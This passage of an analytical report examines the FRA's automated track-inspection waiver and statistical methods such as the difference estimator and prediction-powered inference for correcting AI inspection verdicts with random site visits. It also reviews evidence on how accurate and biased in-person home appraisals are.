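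BNSF's results in North Dakota suggest how large this effect can be. According to testimony by McBeth (2021), BNSF's testing there rose from 9,380 miles to 23,212, while its defect rate fell from 12.33 per 100 miles to 2.32. Those figures imply that the number of defects fell from about 1,160 to 540, which is a real improvement of more than half but smaller than the four-fifths drop in the rate.

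Railroads also choose how to group their lines when calculating the rates, although they can change the groups only once a year. A bad line grouped with many good ones could keep its reduced inspections because the group's average is acceptable.

### Switches, missing spikes and repair times

Inspectors are trained to look for 17 kinds of safety problem besides geometry, including broken ties, missing spikes and objects on the track, according to the twelve senators' letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025). The senators also cited the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a 2021 Amtrak derailment in Joplin, Montana. The board had warned that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track".

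Switches are a particular worry because the instruments can't inspect them or other special track. In 2021, during the test programs, visual inspectors found 14,831 non-geometry defects, and 60% to 80% of such defects were in switches and other special track. The waiver's monthly runs also do not have to cover the tracks that diverge at switches or cross from one line to another.

The railroads' association agrees that people are better at inspecting switches and vegetation. But it argues that defects in ties, spikes and the stone bed usually disturb the track geometry as well, so an instrument will detect their effects. That argument is reasonable for slow deterioration, but it doesn't apply to an object on the track. Even with slow deterioration, an inspector who notices a missing spike before the rail moves gives an earlier warning.

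Supporters also expect inspectors to use the time saved to check switches and other places where they are most useful. Visual inspectors did find 39% more non-geometry defects during the test programs, but this could also be because the track was getting worse or inspectors were reporting more carefully. FRA's waiver does not require railroads to spend the saved time at switches.

The senators objected that a railroad must act immediately when a human inspector finds a defect, but could take up to 72 hours under the association's proposal. The association replied that existing rules already allow two days after an automated inspection of high-speed passenger track. FRA's shorter deadlines answer much of the senators' objection, but they run from when an employee validates the data, which FRA requires only to happen "promptly and without unreasonable delay". In October 2024, the Federal Railroad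 Administration's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) had proposed a stricter rule for geometry inspections generally, under which railroads would have had to act within an hour of detection. It also described the instruments as "not a substitute" for visual inspection.

### Track that passes

Checking every reported defect at the site is a good way to count false alarms, but it can't reveal misses, because nobody has to check track where the instrument reported no defect. The employee who reviews the data can also create a miss by discarding a correct reading as an error, since discarded readings don't get a site check. The railroad is responsible for these site checks, so they need not be independent.

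Most misses will come to light only if an inspector finds them, FRA runs its own instruments over the same track, or a train derails. Of these, only visual inspections happen every week, and the waiver allows railroads to do half as many. If inspectors then report fewer defects, the cause may be better track or fewer inspections. To tell which, FRA would have to estimate how many defects are missed, for example by inspecting randomly chosen track that had passed.

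BNSF's 2021 waiver included a measure of how many defects visual inspection found. Railroads must report those defects under the new waiver too, but only geometry defects from automated runs count toward the limits. An increase in broken ties would not bring back the second weekly visit unless it also disturbed the geometry or led FRA to intervene. FRA can pause the waiver if, for instance, its own inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railroad's.

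FRA's own runs are a good check on the railroads' instruments. According to the Federal Railroad Administration (2024), its vehicles surveyed 188,146 miles from January through November 2024 and recorded 8,452 geometry exceptions, 2,203 of which it classed as safety-critical. That is about 4.5 exceptions per 100 miles, more than twice the waiver's limit, though the surveys covered the national network and may not count defects the same way. FRA may send these vehicles over waiver routes but has not promised to. They also measure mostly the same things as the railroads' instruments, so they could reveal a badly calibrated laser but not a missing bolt.

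Human inspectors need a similar check. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Inspection Time Study* used defects that FRA inspectors found between 2006 and 2009 as an indication of what the railroads' own inspectors miss.

A derailment is the worst way to learn that an inspection missed a defect, and derailments are rare enough that a railroad could inspect badly for some time without having one.

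Camera systems are meant to leave fewer defects that only a person can find. They use learned models to recognize problems in photographs of the track, so they more closely resemble the AI systems that judge roofs. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) noted that such newer systems had not yet proved as accurate or reliable as the required visual inspections, and that no combination of technologies could detect every regulated defect. Matthew Keller, BNSF's general director of rail, said in January 2026 that the company's camera system was "much, much better" than people at finding defects.

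But a railroad decides what its system looks for. According to Murphy (2026), Keller also said that BNSF had chosen not to train the system to find *load-bearing defects*, in which a piece of metal gets jammed between the rail and the plate beneath it. He said that BNSF has thousands of them and that each one found would require trains to slow to 25 miles per hour. Keller doubted that they were a serious danger, although they can break a rail suddenly, according to FRA's manual. BNSF replied that these were his personal views and that the system would need significant development to find such defects reliably.

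If Keller is right, every report that someone checked could be accurate and the system could still miss thousands of defects. More visits would not necessarily fix this, because a company that doesn't want to know about a defect can also avoid finding it with human inspectors. In 2024 FRA found that BNSF's inspectors often left load-bearing and other defects off their reports and seemed reluctant to report conditions that would slow trains.

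### The first months of the waiver

Union Pacific and BNSF began using the new waiver in spring 2026. According to Leffler's *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, CSX planned to start in July on more than 3,000 route miles, using nine automated boxcars and three other vehicles. *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, reports that CSX started on schedule and Norfolk Southern followed in August.

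Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reports that the company's instruments found more than 200 geometry defects on its waiver routes from March to September, and that there were no derailments caused by track there. The lack of derailments is encouraging but weak evidence, because six months is a short time and all the earlier test routes together had only 11 a year before their programs began. Union Pacific also says that 96% of the defects its inspectors found on waiver routes could safely wait for routine maintenance, but the other 4% matter most for deciding how often an inspector should visit.

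BNSF's data shows more directly what people contribute. According to an analysis by BMWED, BNSF's human inspectors found 7,142 defects, only 156 of which concerned geometry. The other 98% or so were of kinds that geometry instruments don't measure. At least 42 of the geometry defects were severe. These may have developed between automated runs, or the instruments may have missed them. BMWED opposes the waiver and has reason to emphasize these numbers. It complains that BNSF redacted information about where it uses its different systems, which makes the results harder to check.

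Norfolk Southern has had four derailments just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after the waiver took effect there on 2 August. The company told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region. If so, fewer visual inspections can't have caused the derailments. Union Pacific's good record is also limited evidence about the effect of reducing inspections, because the company says it still inspects more often than the waiver requires. The Federal Railroad Administration had already written in its decision that a railroad's data can't be used to show that reducing visual inspections is safe if the railroad doesn't actually reduce them.

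## The case for visiting a random sample

The FRA's waiver requires a site check only where the instruments detect a defect. A statistician would keep the instruments but choose the sites to visit at random. An AI system would judge every site, people would visit a few regardless of its verdicts, and their findings would be used to correct the total. This takes far fewer visits than inspecting every site and, unlike a judgement from records alone, gives a margin of error that does not depend on trusting the AI system.

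### Correcting the total

Each roof has a true score of 1 if it is damaged and 0 if it is not, and the AI system's verdict on it is scored the same way. The error is the true score minus the verdict's score, so it is 1 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct verdict. The true share of damaged roofs therefore equals the average verdict score plus the average error across all the roofs.

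The reviewer already knows the average verdict, because the AI system has judged every roof. Only the average error is missing, and visits to a random sample can estimate it:

*estimated share = mean verdict over all sites + mean of (truth − verdict) over the visited sites*

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that over many repeated samples it would average out to the true share. Every roof is equally likely to be visited, so errors among the visited roofs are not systematically larger or smaller than errors among all roofs. If an AI system misses a lot of damage overall, it will tend to miss a lot in the sample too, and the correction will be correspondingly larger.

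The estimate is unbiased even if the AI system's verdicts are useless. Suppose 15% of roofs are damaged. If the system labels every roof sound, the average verdict is 0% and the correction averages 15 points. If it labels every roof damaged, the average verdict is 100% and the correction averages −85 points. The estimate from any single sample can still be wrong by chance, and the likely size of the error depends partly on how good the AI system is.

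### Three hundred visits

The AI system in the roof example flagged 12% of 10,000 roofs as damaged. Suppose inspectors visit 300 of the 10,000 at random and find 45 damaged roofs:

| | Damaged | Not damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system flagged it | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| AI system did not flag it | 15 | 249 | 264 |
| Total | 45 | 255 | 300 |

There are 15 misses and 6 false alarms, so the average error is (15 − 6) / 300, or 3 percentage points. The estimate is 12% + 3% = 15%, or about 1,500 damaged roofs instead of 1,200.

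The visits alone also give 15%, since 45 of the 300 roofs were damaged, but including the AI system's verdicts reduces the margin of error. The 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(variance / number of visits). For the visits alone, the variance is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, and the margin is 4.0 points. For the combined estimate, the variance depends only on the system's errors. The system was wrong about 21 of the 300 roofs, so the average squared error is 0.07. Subtracting the square of the average error, 0.03², leaves a variance of 0.0691 and a margin of about 3.0 points. Reaching that margin without the AI system would take about 550 visits.

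The combined estimate is more precise because it uses the verdict for every roof, which cancels part of the sampling error. Suppose the sample had happened to include 42 flagged roofs instead of 36, with 35 damaged and 7 undamaged, and again 15 misses. The visits alone would give 16.7%, because the sample contained too many flagged roofs. The combined estimate would be 14.7%, because the average verdict over all 10,000 roofs is still 12% and the correction is (15 − 7) / 300.

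Three hundred random visits would give about the same margin of error for a million roofs as for 10,000, so sampling suits anyone with a large territory and a small staff. However, halving that margin takes about four times as many visits.

### From 1976 to the Amazon

Survey statisticians call this formula the *difference estimator* and trace it to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. It is still a starting point for government statistics. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) builds on it and notes that the difference estimator is unbiased no matter how poor the predictions are.

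Machine learning researchers introduced the same formula in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the two versions are algebraically identical. Mozer credits the 2023 work with extending the method to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, and with allowing predictions from a model that nobody needs to understand. But survey statisticians had already spent decades working out where to send people and how to check whether errors differ between groups, and Mozer finds little of this in the newer literature.

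In *Prediction-powered inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test on physical sites, estimating the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015. They had 1,596 parcels of land whose true condition people had established largely through field visits, and a learned model's predictions from satellite images. In each of 100 trials, they picked some parcels at random, treated those as visited, and hid the truth about the rest.

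Treating the predictions as true gave a narrow interval that did not contain the real share of lost forest. The visited parcels alone gave a wide interval that did contain it. Combining the predictions with the visits gave an interval that also contained the real share but was narrower than the one from visits alone. To show that any deforestation had occurred, the researchers needed 21 visited parcels with the predictions and 35 without them.

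That is a saving of 40%, but the test was easy in two respects. It only had to detect some loss of forest, and measuring the loss to within a few percentage points would take many more than 21 visits. The researchers also knew the truth about every parcel beforehand, so they could draw a perfect random sample without anyone having to reach the parcels. In the same paper, the saving was about 15% for a question about gene expression and 60% for one about proteins.

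*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) covers organizations that have no existing model and must train one on the visited sites. The method divides those sites into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so no model predicts a site it was trained on. With 3,192 data points from the Amazon, it also gave narrower intervals than field measurements alone. The paper presents the method as a way to reduce field visits.

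Visits are needed to correct remote predictions, but relying on visits alone may work almost as badly as relying on predictions alone. In *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how house prices relate to income, road density and nighttime lights. When they treated satellite-based predictions of roads and lights as real measurements, they consistently overestimated the effect of the lights. When they used only the 1,500 sites with real measurements, the estimate was right on average, but it varied so much between samples that it was sometimes further from the truth than the biased one.

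### How many visits an AI system saves

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule for planning visits. The share of visits that an AI system saves is roughly *R*², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth. In the roof example *R*² is 0.50, which roughly halves the number of visits. An *R*² of 0.9 would cut it by up to 90%.

The simple estimate above saves about 46%, slightly less than the rule predicts, because it gives the AI system's verdicts full weight. *PPI++* (2023) introduced an adjustable weight, *λ*:

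*estimated share = mean truth over visited sites + λ × (mean verdict over all sites − mean verdict over visited sites)*

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI system. The best value is close to the covariance of truth and verdict divided by the variance of the verdicts. For the roofs, that is 0.082 / 0.1056, or about 0.78. With this weight, the margin falls from 3.0 points to 2.9, and 300 visits give the same precision as about 600 visits without the AI system.

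Tuning makes little difference in the roof example because the AI system is fairly good. *PPI++* also found almost no difference between the tuned and untuned methods on the Amazon data, where the predictions were very accurate. Tuning matters more when the system is bad. If it flagged 12% of roofs at random, the untuned estimate would still be right on average, but its margin would be 5.5 points, worse than the 4.0 from the visits alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the visited share is small, the untuned method helps only if the variance of the verdicts is less than twice their covariance with the truth. With a useless system, tuning shrinks the weight on the verdicts toward 0, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the visits.

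Even a system that tends to be wrong can be useful, because squaring the correlation removes its sign. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) makes this point about automatic scores of machine translation. If a fault swapped the labels "damaged" and "undamaged", a negative weight would recover all the information.

*R*² can be much lower than a system's advertised accuracy. The AI system was right about 279 of the 300 visited roofs, or 93%, but its *R*² is only 0.50. A system that called every roof sound would be 85% accurate but save no visits, because its verdicts would not help distinguish damaged roofs from sound ones. To calculate the saving in advance, Chen and colleagues need the share of sites that have the defect (15% here), the share of defective sites that the system catches (67%) and the share of sound sites that it passes (98%).

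AI predictions can be useful even when they are only modestly accurate. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes this argument for opinion surveys, where predictions are cheap and real answers are expensive. The same applies to roofs, because once somebody has paid for the images, predictions are cheap but visits are still expensive.

The saving can grow if the AI system reports probabilities, because a verdict of "undamaged" doesn't distinguish a roof with an estimated 45% chance of damage from one with a 2% chance. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) used models' full probabilities for wine ratings, types of forest cover and the politeness of messages, and got narrower intervals than methods that use a single prediction for each case.

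### Why visiting the flagged roofs is not enough

An insurer with money for 300 visits might well send inspectors only to flagged roofs, because those seem to be the damaged ones. The inspectors would find about 250 damaged roofs and 50 false alarms, but none of the damaged roofs that weren't flagged.

Visiting more flagged roofs would not help. If the sample is typical, about 500 of the 8,800 unflagged roofs are damaged and about 200 of the 1,200 flagged ones are not. Inspectors who made four times as many visits, covering all 1,200 flagged roofs, would remove the 200 false alarms and report that 10% of the roofs were damaged. The AI system's original 12% was closer to the true 15% because its false alarms offset some of its misses.

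Checking flagged roofs makes sense when the aim is to repair them or to avoid dropping customers whose roofs are sound. Of the 300 random visits, 249 were to unflagged roofs that were sound, and 15 were to unflagged roofs that were not. Finding those 15 required visiting unflagged roofs, even though most were sound.

### Giving some sites a better chance

A random sample doesn't have to give every site the same chance of a visit. In *stratified sampling*, planners divide the sites into groups and draw a separate random sample from each. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the classic rule for dividing visits among groups in 1934. It makes the number of visits to each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by its standard deviation, which here is that of the AI system's errors. If the cost per visit differs between groups, planners also divide by its square root, so a group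 where each visit costs four times as much gets half as many visits as it otherwise would.

Splitting the roofs by verdict alone gains little. The rule would send 54 inspectors' visits to flagged roofs and 246 to the others, and the margin would be 2.8 points instead of 2.9. The gain is larger if the AI system can also identify the roofs that it is unsure about, perhaps because trees or shadow hide part of them. Suppose it is unsure about 1,000 of the unflagged roofs and that these contain 350 of the 500 misses:

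| Group | Roofs | Damaged | Visits | Roofs each visit represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 1,000 | 67 | 18 |
| Not flagged, system unsure | 1,000 | 350 | 72 | 14 |
| Not flagged, system confident | 7,800 | 150 | 161 | 48 |

The margin is now about 2.3 points, and matching it without the AI system would take about 960 simple random visits. In practice, planners don't know the numbers of damaged roofs beforehand and have to guess them from earlier visits. A poor guess widens the margin but doesn't bias the estimate.

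The last column of the table is essential. About 84 of these 300 visits would find damage, but that doesn't mean 28% of all the roofs were damaged, because the sample deliberately overrepresents doubtful roofs. Each result has to be weighted by the number of roofs it represents, which is possible only if the planners recorded each roof's chance of being visited.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, take this further by giving each site its own probability of being visited. They prove that the best probability is proportional to the size of the model's likely error there. For a yes-or-no question, they measure uncertainty as twice the smaller of the model's two probabilities, so a roof with a 50% chance of damage scores 1 and a roof with a 2% chance scores 0.04. They then divide each error found on a visit by that site's probability of being visited. In the best cases,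 in experiments with opinion surveys, census records and proteins, this saved 80% or more of the labels that a simple random sample without a model would have needed.

An AI system can also be confidently wrong. Suppose it is so sure that a rotten roof is sound that the roof has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a visit. If inspectors visit it anyway, it will count as 1,000 roofs and add 10 points to the estimate. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing in some uniform sampling. If half of each roof's probability comes from an equal share of the 300 visits, the rotten roof's chance rises to about 1 in 65, and finding it adds only 0.6 points. The mixing also gives every roof some chance of a visit, without which the sample could never reveal damage to that roof.

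Their method decides separately for each site whether to visit, so the number of visits varies. A plan for 300 roof visits could easily produce 270 or 330, which is awkward when the inspectors are already hired. Skalnes and Oberst (2026) show in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* how to fix the number of visits while keeping the unequal probabilities. In large samples this is never less precise than letting the number vary, and it can be much more precise when the predictions are poor. They also warn that when a very bad model chooses the probabilities, a simple random sample can beat both methods.

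Inspectors can easily spoil carefully set selection probabilities in the field. An inspector who finds a locked gate and examines the house next door instead changes, by an unknown amount, each house's chance of being inspected.

### Errors outside the margin

The margin of error reflects the chance involved in choosing which roofs to visit and very little else, and in a very small sample it may not reflect even that accurately. With 20 random visits instead of 300, there is about a 23% chance that every verdict checked would be correct. The estimate would then be 12% with a calculated margin of zero, although the true share is 15%. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed measurements, the tuned method beats visits alone only if the correlation between predictions and truth exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of visits. For 20 visits, that threshold is about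 0.24. The correlation for the roofs is 0.71, well above the threshold, so the greater danger in this case is that the calculated margin will be too small.

Neighboring roofs often resemble each other, since the same builder may have put them up and the same storm may have hit them. Shirota (2026) notes in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* that this doesn't bias the estimate if planners know every roof's probability of a visit and use it. But inspectors save travel time by visiting whole streets, and the tenth roof on a street may add little to the first nine. If they visited ten roofs on each of 30 streets, and the AI system's errors on the same street had a correlation of 0.2, the 300 visits would give only about as much precision as 107 independent ones. The margin of error would be 5.0 points, but the ordinary formula would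 give 3.0. Kluger and colleagues handle this by resampling whole clusters of sites when they calculate the confidence interval.

Shirota is more worried about analysts ignoring that some places were more likely to be measured than others. A correction that works for the overall average can still distort an estimate of how the outcome changes with, say, elevation. The standard error doesn't reflect this distortion because it measures only how much results vary between samples.

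Refusals cause a similar problem. Owners who know their roof is bad may be less willing to let an inspector onto it. If 30 of the 300 owners refuse, the true share of damage in the sample could be anywhere in a 10-point range. Song and colleagues find that every method they tested, including visits alone, gives biased estimates when the reason a measurement is missing is related to the measurement itself.

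The sites or the AI system can also change after the draw. If hail damaged a site between the system's verdict and the visit, the system would wrongly appear to have missed the damage. Mozer warns that providers often update language models without notice, so an old version may have judged the visited cases and a new version the others. The correction would then apply to a model no longer in use. The simplest protection is to save one version's verdicts for every site before drawing the sample, and then to visit quickly.

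Data from visits used to train the AI system shouldn't also be used to correct its estimates, at least without the kind of data splitting that *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* uses. A model tends to make smaller errors on cases it has learned from, so the correction is too small and the interval too narrow. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with house prices predicted from satellite images.

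Random sampling also doesn't correct inspectors' mistakes. If inspectors miss one damaged roof in ten, their count of 45 means that about 50 were damaged, and the true share is closer to 17% than 15%. More visits by the same inspectors would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be too low.

An overall total can also be correct while the totals for particular groups are wrong. Suppose half of the roofs are in a leafy district where the AI system understates damage by 5 points, and half are in an open district where it understates damage by 1 point. Adding the overall correction of 3 points to each district would leave damage understated by 2 points in the leafy one and overstated by 2 points in the open one. Mozer shows that more visits can't remove this kind of error from a comparison. Calculating a separate correction for each group does remove it, but requires enough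 visits in each.

### When one visit pays

Owners can't tell from the 15% estimate whether their own roof is damaged. The AI system had passed 264 of the visited roofs, and 15 of those were damaged, so a roof it passes has about a 5.7% chance of being damaged. Somebody has to decide whether that chance justifies a visit.

Visiting a single site is worthwhile when the chance of finding an error, multiplied by the loss that finding it would avoid, exceeds the cost of the visit. If a visit costs $200 and finding an error avoids a $20,000 loss, the visit is worthwhile when the chance of finding one is above 1%.

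By that rule, the insurer should visit every unflagged roof. A 5.7% chance of avoiding a $20,000 loss is worth about $1,100, more than five times the cost of a visit. Visiting all 8,800 roofs would cost $1.76 million and find about 500 that the AI system missed, avoiding about $10 million in losses. In this example, the random sample mainly shows that the insurer relies too much on the system. If the system had missed only 50 damaged roofs among the 8,800, the chance of finding damage on each visit would be about 0.6%, and routine visits would cost more than they saved.

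The answer depends heavily on the loss avoided, which is easy to overstate. It includes only what someone saves by learning of the error in time, minus the cost of any repair. If that were $5,000, a visit would need a 4% chance of revealing an error to pay for itself. Visits to the 1,000 low-confidence roofs would still easily meet that threshold, since 35% of them are damaged, but visits to the 7,800 high-confidence roofs would not, since fewer than 2% are.

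The relevant chance is also the chance that a visit reveals an error, which depends on the visitor. In the Reno warehouse, a visitor who didn't cut the vinyl would have had almost no chance of finding the error.

Whether a visit is worth the money also depends on whose losses are counted. An insurer that drops a customer over a false alarm loses one premium, so it may decide against a $200 visit. The customer may have to pay for a new roof or go without cover, so the same visit could be well worth the money to them. This is one reason regulators might require a visit that an insurer would rationally skip.

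The cost rule undervalues random visits because it counts only what a visit reveals about one site. A random visit also helps estimate the errors at all the other sites and the probabilities that the rule requires. An organization can combine the two approaches by always visiting the sites with the most at stake and sampling the rest at random. When it estimates total errors, each site that was certain to be visited counts only for itself.

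## How accurate in-person visits are: evidence from home appraisals

A random sample can correct an AI system's errors only if the people who make the visits get the right answer. Home appraisals are a good way to check this because American mortgage lenders send appraisers to many houses, and sometimes two appraisers visit the same house within a few months. In an ordinary appraisal, a person visits the house and judges its value. Some newer alternatives use a statistical model instead of a person's judgement, and some skip the visit.

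### Who goes to the house and who decides

A mortgage lender wants to know what a home would sell for if the borrower stopped paying, so it hires an appraiser to give an independent estimate. Lenders sell many of their loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that set rules for which kinds of appraisal they accept.

The appraiser tours the home, records its size and features, and rates its condition and quality of construction, each from 1 (best) to 6. The remaining steps don't require entering the home. The appraiser finds recent sales of similar homes, known as *comparables*, adjusts their prices for differences such as an extra bathroom, and weighs the adjusted prices to reach a single value for the home.

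The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA Did Not Document Reviews of Desktop Appraisal Reports* (2023), an audit of the agency that regulates both companies, describes four alternatives:

| Method | Who visits the home | Who judges the value |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional appraisal | Appraiser | The same appraiser |
| Hybrid appraisal | Trained collector | Appraiser, remotely |
| Waiver with property data | Trained collector | Model |
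| Desktop appraisal | Nobody | Appraiser, remotely |
| Waiver | Nobody | Model |

The collector may be a real estate agent, a home inspector or a trainee appraiser. Desktop appraisals made up less than 1% of the two companies' loans at the time of the audit, so most of the useful evidence is about the other methods.

### Two visitors, one house

In *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016) identified 8,533 homes that two appraisers had visited within six months of each other, between 2012 and 2015. Fannie Mae had taken over the homes after foreclosures and hired an appraiser to help it market each one. When a buyer agreed to a price and applied for a mortgage, the lender hired a second appraiser. Nobody repaired or altered the homes between the appraisals, and a contractor cleaned them at least monthly. The appraisals were 82 days apart on average.

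The appraisers gave different numbers of bedrooms for 8.7% of the homes. The floor areas they reported differed by more than 1% for 59.4% of the homes. But 1% of the average home was only about 17 square feet, so much of that disagreement may be ordinary measurement error.

The lenders' appraisers and Fannie Mae's appraisers gave the same rating for condition on only 55.9% of homes, and for quality on 60.1%. Even these figures overstate how well the appraisers did, because most of the homes were in the middle of the scale, where ratings often match by chance. If the lenders' appraisers had given the same ratings in the same proportions but at random, they would still have agreed with Fannie Mae's appraisers on about 47% of homes for condition and 55% for quality, according to the study's cross-tabulations. Visiting the house raised agreement by only nine percentage points for condition and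 five for quality.

Appraisers agreed least about the homes in the worst condition. Fannie Mae's appraisers rated 909 homes C5, labeled "obvious deferred maintenance" in the study. The lenders' appraisers gave 6.9% of those homes the same rating and called 15.5% well maintained.

When two appraisers give a home different condition ratings, at least one is wrong. This happened for 44.1% of homes, so at least 22% of the condition ratings were wrong. If researchers had used these appraisals as ground truth, an AI system that rated every home correctly would have seemed wrong at least 22% of the time.

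A condition rating sums up a whole house in one number, and the line between "adequately maintained" and "well-maintained" is vague, so the 22% figure doesn't show how often appraisers would overlook an obvious defect such as a hole in the roof. Eriksen and colleagues suspect that the official definitions are unclear or that appraisers don't follow them, and recommend adding pictures and more specific language. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have required a new reporting format since 2 November 2026, a date Lee (2026) had reported in advance in *MISMO issues appraisal spec updates to support UAD 3.6*. According to Finkelstein (2026), in *Not ready for UAD 3.6 by Nov. 2?*, lenders could request exceptions. Repeating the comparison of paired appraisals would show whether the new format makes appraisers agree more often.

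However, Fannie Mae's *Controlling For Collateral Defects* (2025) tells lenders that appraisers sometimes overlook structural problems entirely, and sometimes mention one but conclude that it needs no action. In one example, an appraiser described a roof as "fair" when it was incomplete or under repair. Fannie Mae illustrates the mistake with a photograph and advises lenders to inspect appraisal photos closely. A remote reviewer can therefore correct a visitor's mistake if the visitor photographed the defect.

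### Knowing the price

The lenders' appraisers knew what the buyer had agreed to pay, but Fannie Mae's appraisers valued the homes before there was a buyer. On average, the lenders' appraisers valued the same homes 5.7% higher, or 4.2% higher after adjusting for rising local prices. That is about $6,600 on a home at the study's average contract price. In the journal version of the paper, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2020) give a range of 4.2% to 8.3%.

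Most of this difference arose after the tour. A gap of 3.1% remained after the researchers allowed for differences in how the two appraisers had described the home. The lenders' appraisers used fewer comparables, 3.8 on average against 6.4, and were more likely to choose ones that had sold for more than the contract price. They also adjusted the comparables' prices more generously. They nearly always gave more weight to the higher adjusted prices when a plain average would have fallen short of the contract price, but rarely did so when the average already reached it.

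As a result, appraisers who knew the contract price set 92.7% of their valuations at or above it, compared with 44.7% for appraisers who didn't. The first group matched the price exactly for 19.2% of homes, and the second for 3.0%.

The two appraisers also had different clients. Fannie Mae wanted to know what a home might sell for, while the lender had a loan to close, so some of the 4.2% may reflect who was paying the appraiser. But the way appraisers weighted comparables changed suddenly right at the contract price, which is hard to explain unless they were aiming for that price. The homes were also all foreclosures, but appraisals for home purchases generally met or exceeded the contract price about as often (92.4% of 3.75 million appraisals).

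*Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues, 2018, Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper) found the same pattern in a national sample. About 30% of appraisals equaled the contract price exactly, and fewer than 10% were below it. The sample included loans that fell through, so the shortage of low appraisals can't be explained by low appraisals ending the sale.

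They explain the pattern with a model of the appraiser's incentives. Lenders must base a loan on the contract price or the appraised value, whichever is lower. A low appraisal may therefore force the buyer to find more cash, renegotiate or give up, and the appraiser depends on lenders for more work. An inflated appraisal exposes the lender to a riskier loan. In the simplest version of the model, an appraiser whose honest estimate is below the contract price reports:

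*reported value = the smaller of v and a + b / (2d)*

Here *v* is the contract price and *a* is the honest estimate, both as logarithms so that differences are proportional. The appraiser's penalty for endangering the sale rises with *b*, and the penalty for inflating the value rises with *d*. The appraiser will exceed the honest estimate by at most *b* / (2*d*).

Suppose that limit is about 5% and the contract price is $300,000. An honest estimate of $290,000 becomes $300,000, and one of $270,000 becomes about $283,500. A lender who receives an appraisal of $300,000 can't tell whether the appraiser thought the home was worth that much or only $287,000. Calem and colleagues call this *information loss*. The model predicts that the loss will be worst for loans at thresholds such as 80% of the home's value, above which borrowing becomes more expensive, and the data match this prediction.

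An in-person visit can also produce a misleading record. In *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias*, Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu (2024) used more than 28 million sets of reported features to compare how the same appraiser described the same property on different occasions. Some appraisers appeared to understate the features of a comparable when they needed to justify a high contract price, since a home looks more valuable if a smaller one nearby sold for the same amount. Almost a third of the appraisers whose descriptions the researchers could compare significantly understated a comparable's features in more than 10% of their appraisals. Understatements that coincide with a need for a higher value are harder to explain as carelessness, although inconsistency alone doesn't prove intent.

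Eriksen, Fout and colleagues recommend withholding the contract price from appraisers. Appraisers would then have no price to aim for, but their valuations would still be imprecise. Only 60.6% of the valuations by Fannie Mae's appraisers came within 10% of the price that a buyer later agreed to pay. For the lenders' appraisers, who had seen the contract price, the figure was 84.3%.

Meeting the owner may influence appraisers too. Williamson and Palim (2022), in *Appraising the Appraisal*, compared 1.8 million refinancing appraisals with estimates from Fannie Mae's automated valuation models. In majority-Black neighborhoods, appraisers valued 23% of white-owned homes at least 10% above the model's estimate, compared with 13% of Black-owned homes. Undervaluation showed no notable racial pattern. The researchers say the results indicate possible bias but are not conclusive, because gentrification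 and other factors could explain them. Fannie Mae built its valuation models from past appraisals, so they are not a fully independent benchmark. Williamson and Palim still favor more desktop and hybrid appraisals, partly because they reduce contact between owners and appraisers.

### Loans without a visit

Freddie Mac (2021) used much of this research to argue against relying only on full appraisals. It told its regulator that the weakest part of an appraisal was the analysis, which had changed little in decades. Appraisers still typically listed three comparable sales, which Freddie Mac attributed largely to how many fit on a sheet of paper. Hybrid and desktop appraisals change how someone collects facts about a home but mostly keep the same analysis.

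Freddie Mac's waiver program, Automated Collateral Evaluation (ACE), replaces the analysis as well. The lender submits the contract price, or its own estimate of the value if the owner is refinancing. One model estimates the home's value from public records, past sales and other data, and calculates a confidence level for the estimate. Another model assesses the home's condition. If the results are good enough, Freddie Mac accepts the lender's figure without requiring a visit. Freddie Mac also releases the lender from responsibility for the home's value and condition, so the lender has less reason to look for defects.

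Karamon and McManus (2024), in *Lowering Credit Risk*, studied 5.54 million loans that Freddie Mac bought, 3.26 million of them with appraisal waivers. Borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on 1.09% of the loans with waivers and 1.66% of the eligible loans with appraisals. Borrowers with waivers had better credit on average, but delinquency was still 8.9% lower with a waiver after the researchers adjusted for credit scores, debts, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and other differences. It was 13.9% lower if they also ignored delinquencies during COVID-19 payment relief.

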